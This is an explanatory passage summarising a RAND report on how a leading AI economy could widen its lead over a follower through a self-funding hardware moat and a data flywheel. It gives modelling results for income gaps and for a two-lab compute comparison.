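The two-lab model keeps the compute ratio R fixed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines what happens if the leader in AI can use the money its lead earns to widen that lead. The report is about competing economies rather than companies, and it tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have.

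The author's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a "hardware moat", in which income from AI pays for chips, and the chips bring better models and more income. This can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the follower can't build hardware as fast as the leader. It also describes a "development flywheel", in which wide use of AI produces data that improves the AI.

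Between 40% and 60% of 4,000 combinations of assumptions led to a hundredfold gap in income that was still growing, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment could adjust. In 96% of those cases, AI sped up its own improvement. Only 82 of the 4,000 combinations reached such a gap through economic accumulation alone, nearly all through the hardware moat. These took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about ten for an intelligence explosion. Like the 49% in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, these percentages depend on the chosen range of assumptions and aren't probabilities.

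In the two-lab case, a compute advantage helps the leader mainly by letting it train larger models. If that advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, the leader's lead in methods grows only from 5.4 to 7.5 months, because its discoveries still leak. The lead from larger training runs doubles, from 11 months to 22. Leakage doesn't reduce this second lead, so the follower can narrow it only by getting more chips.
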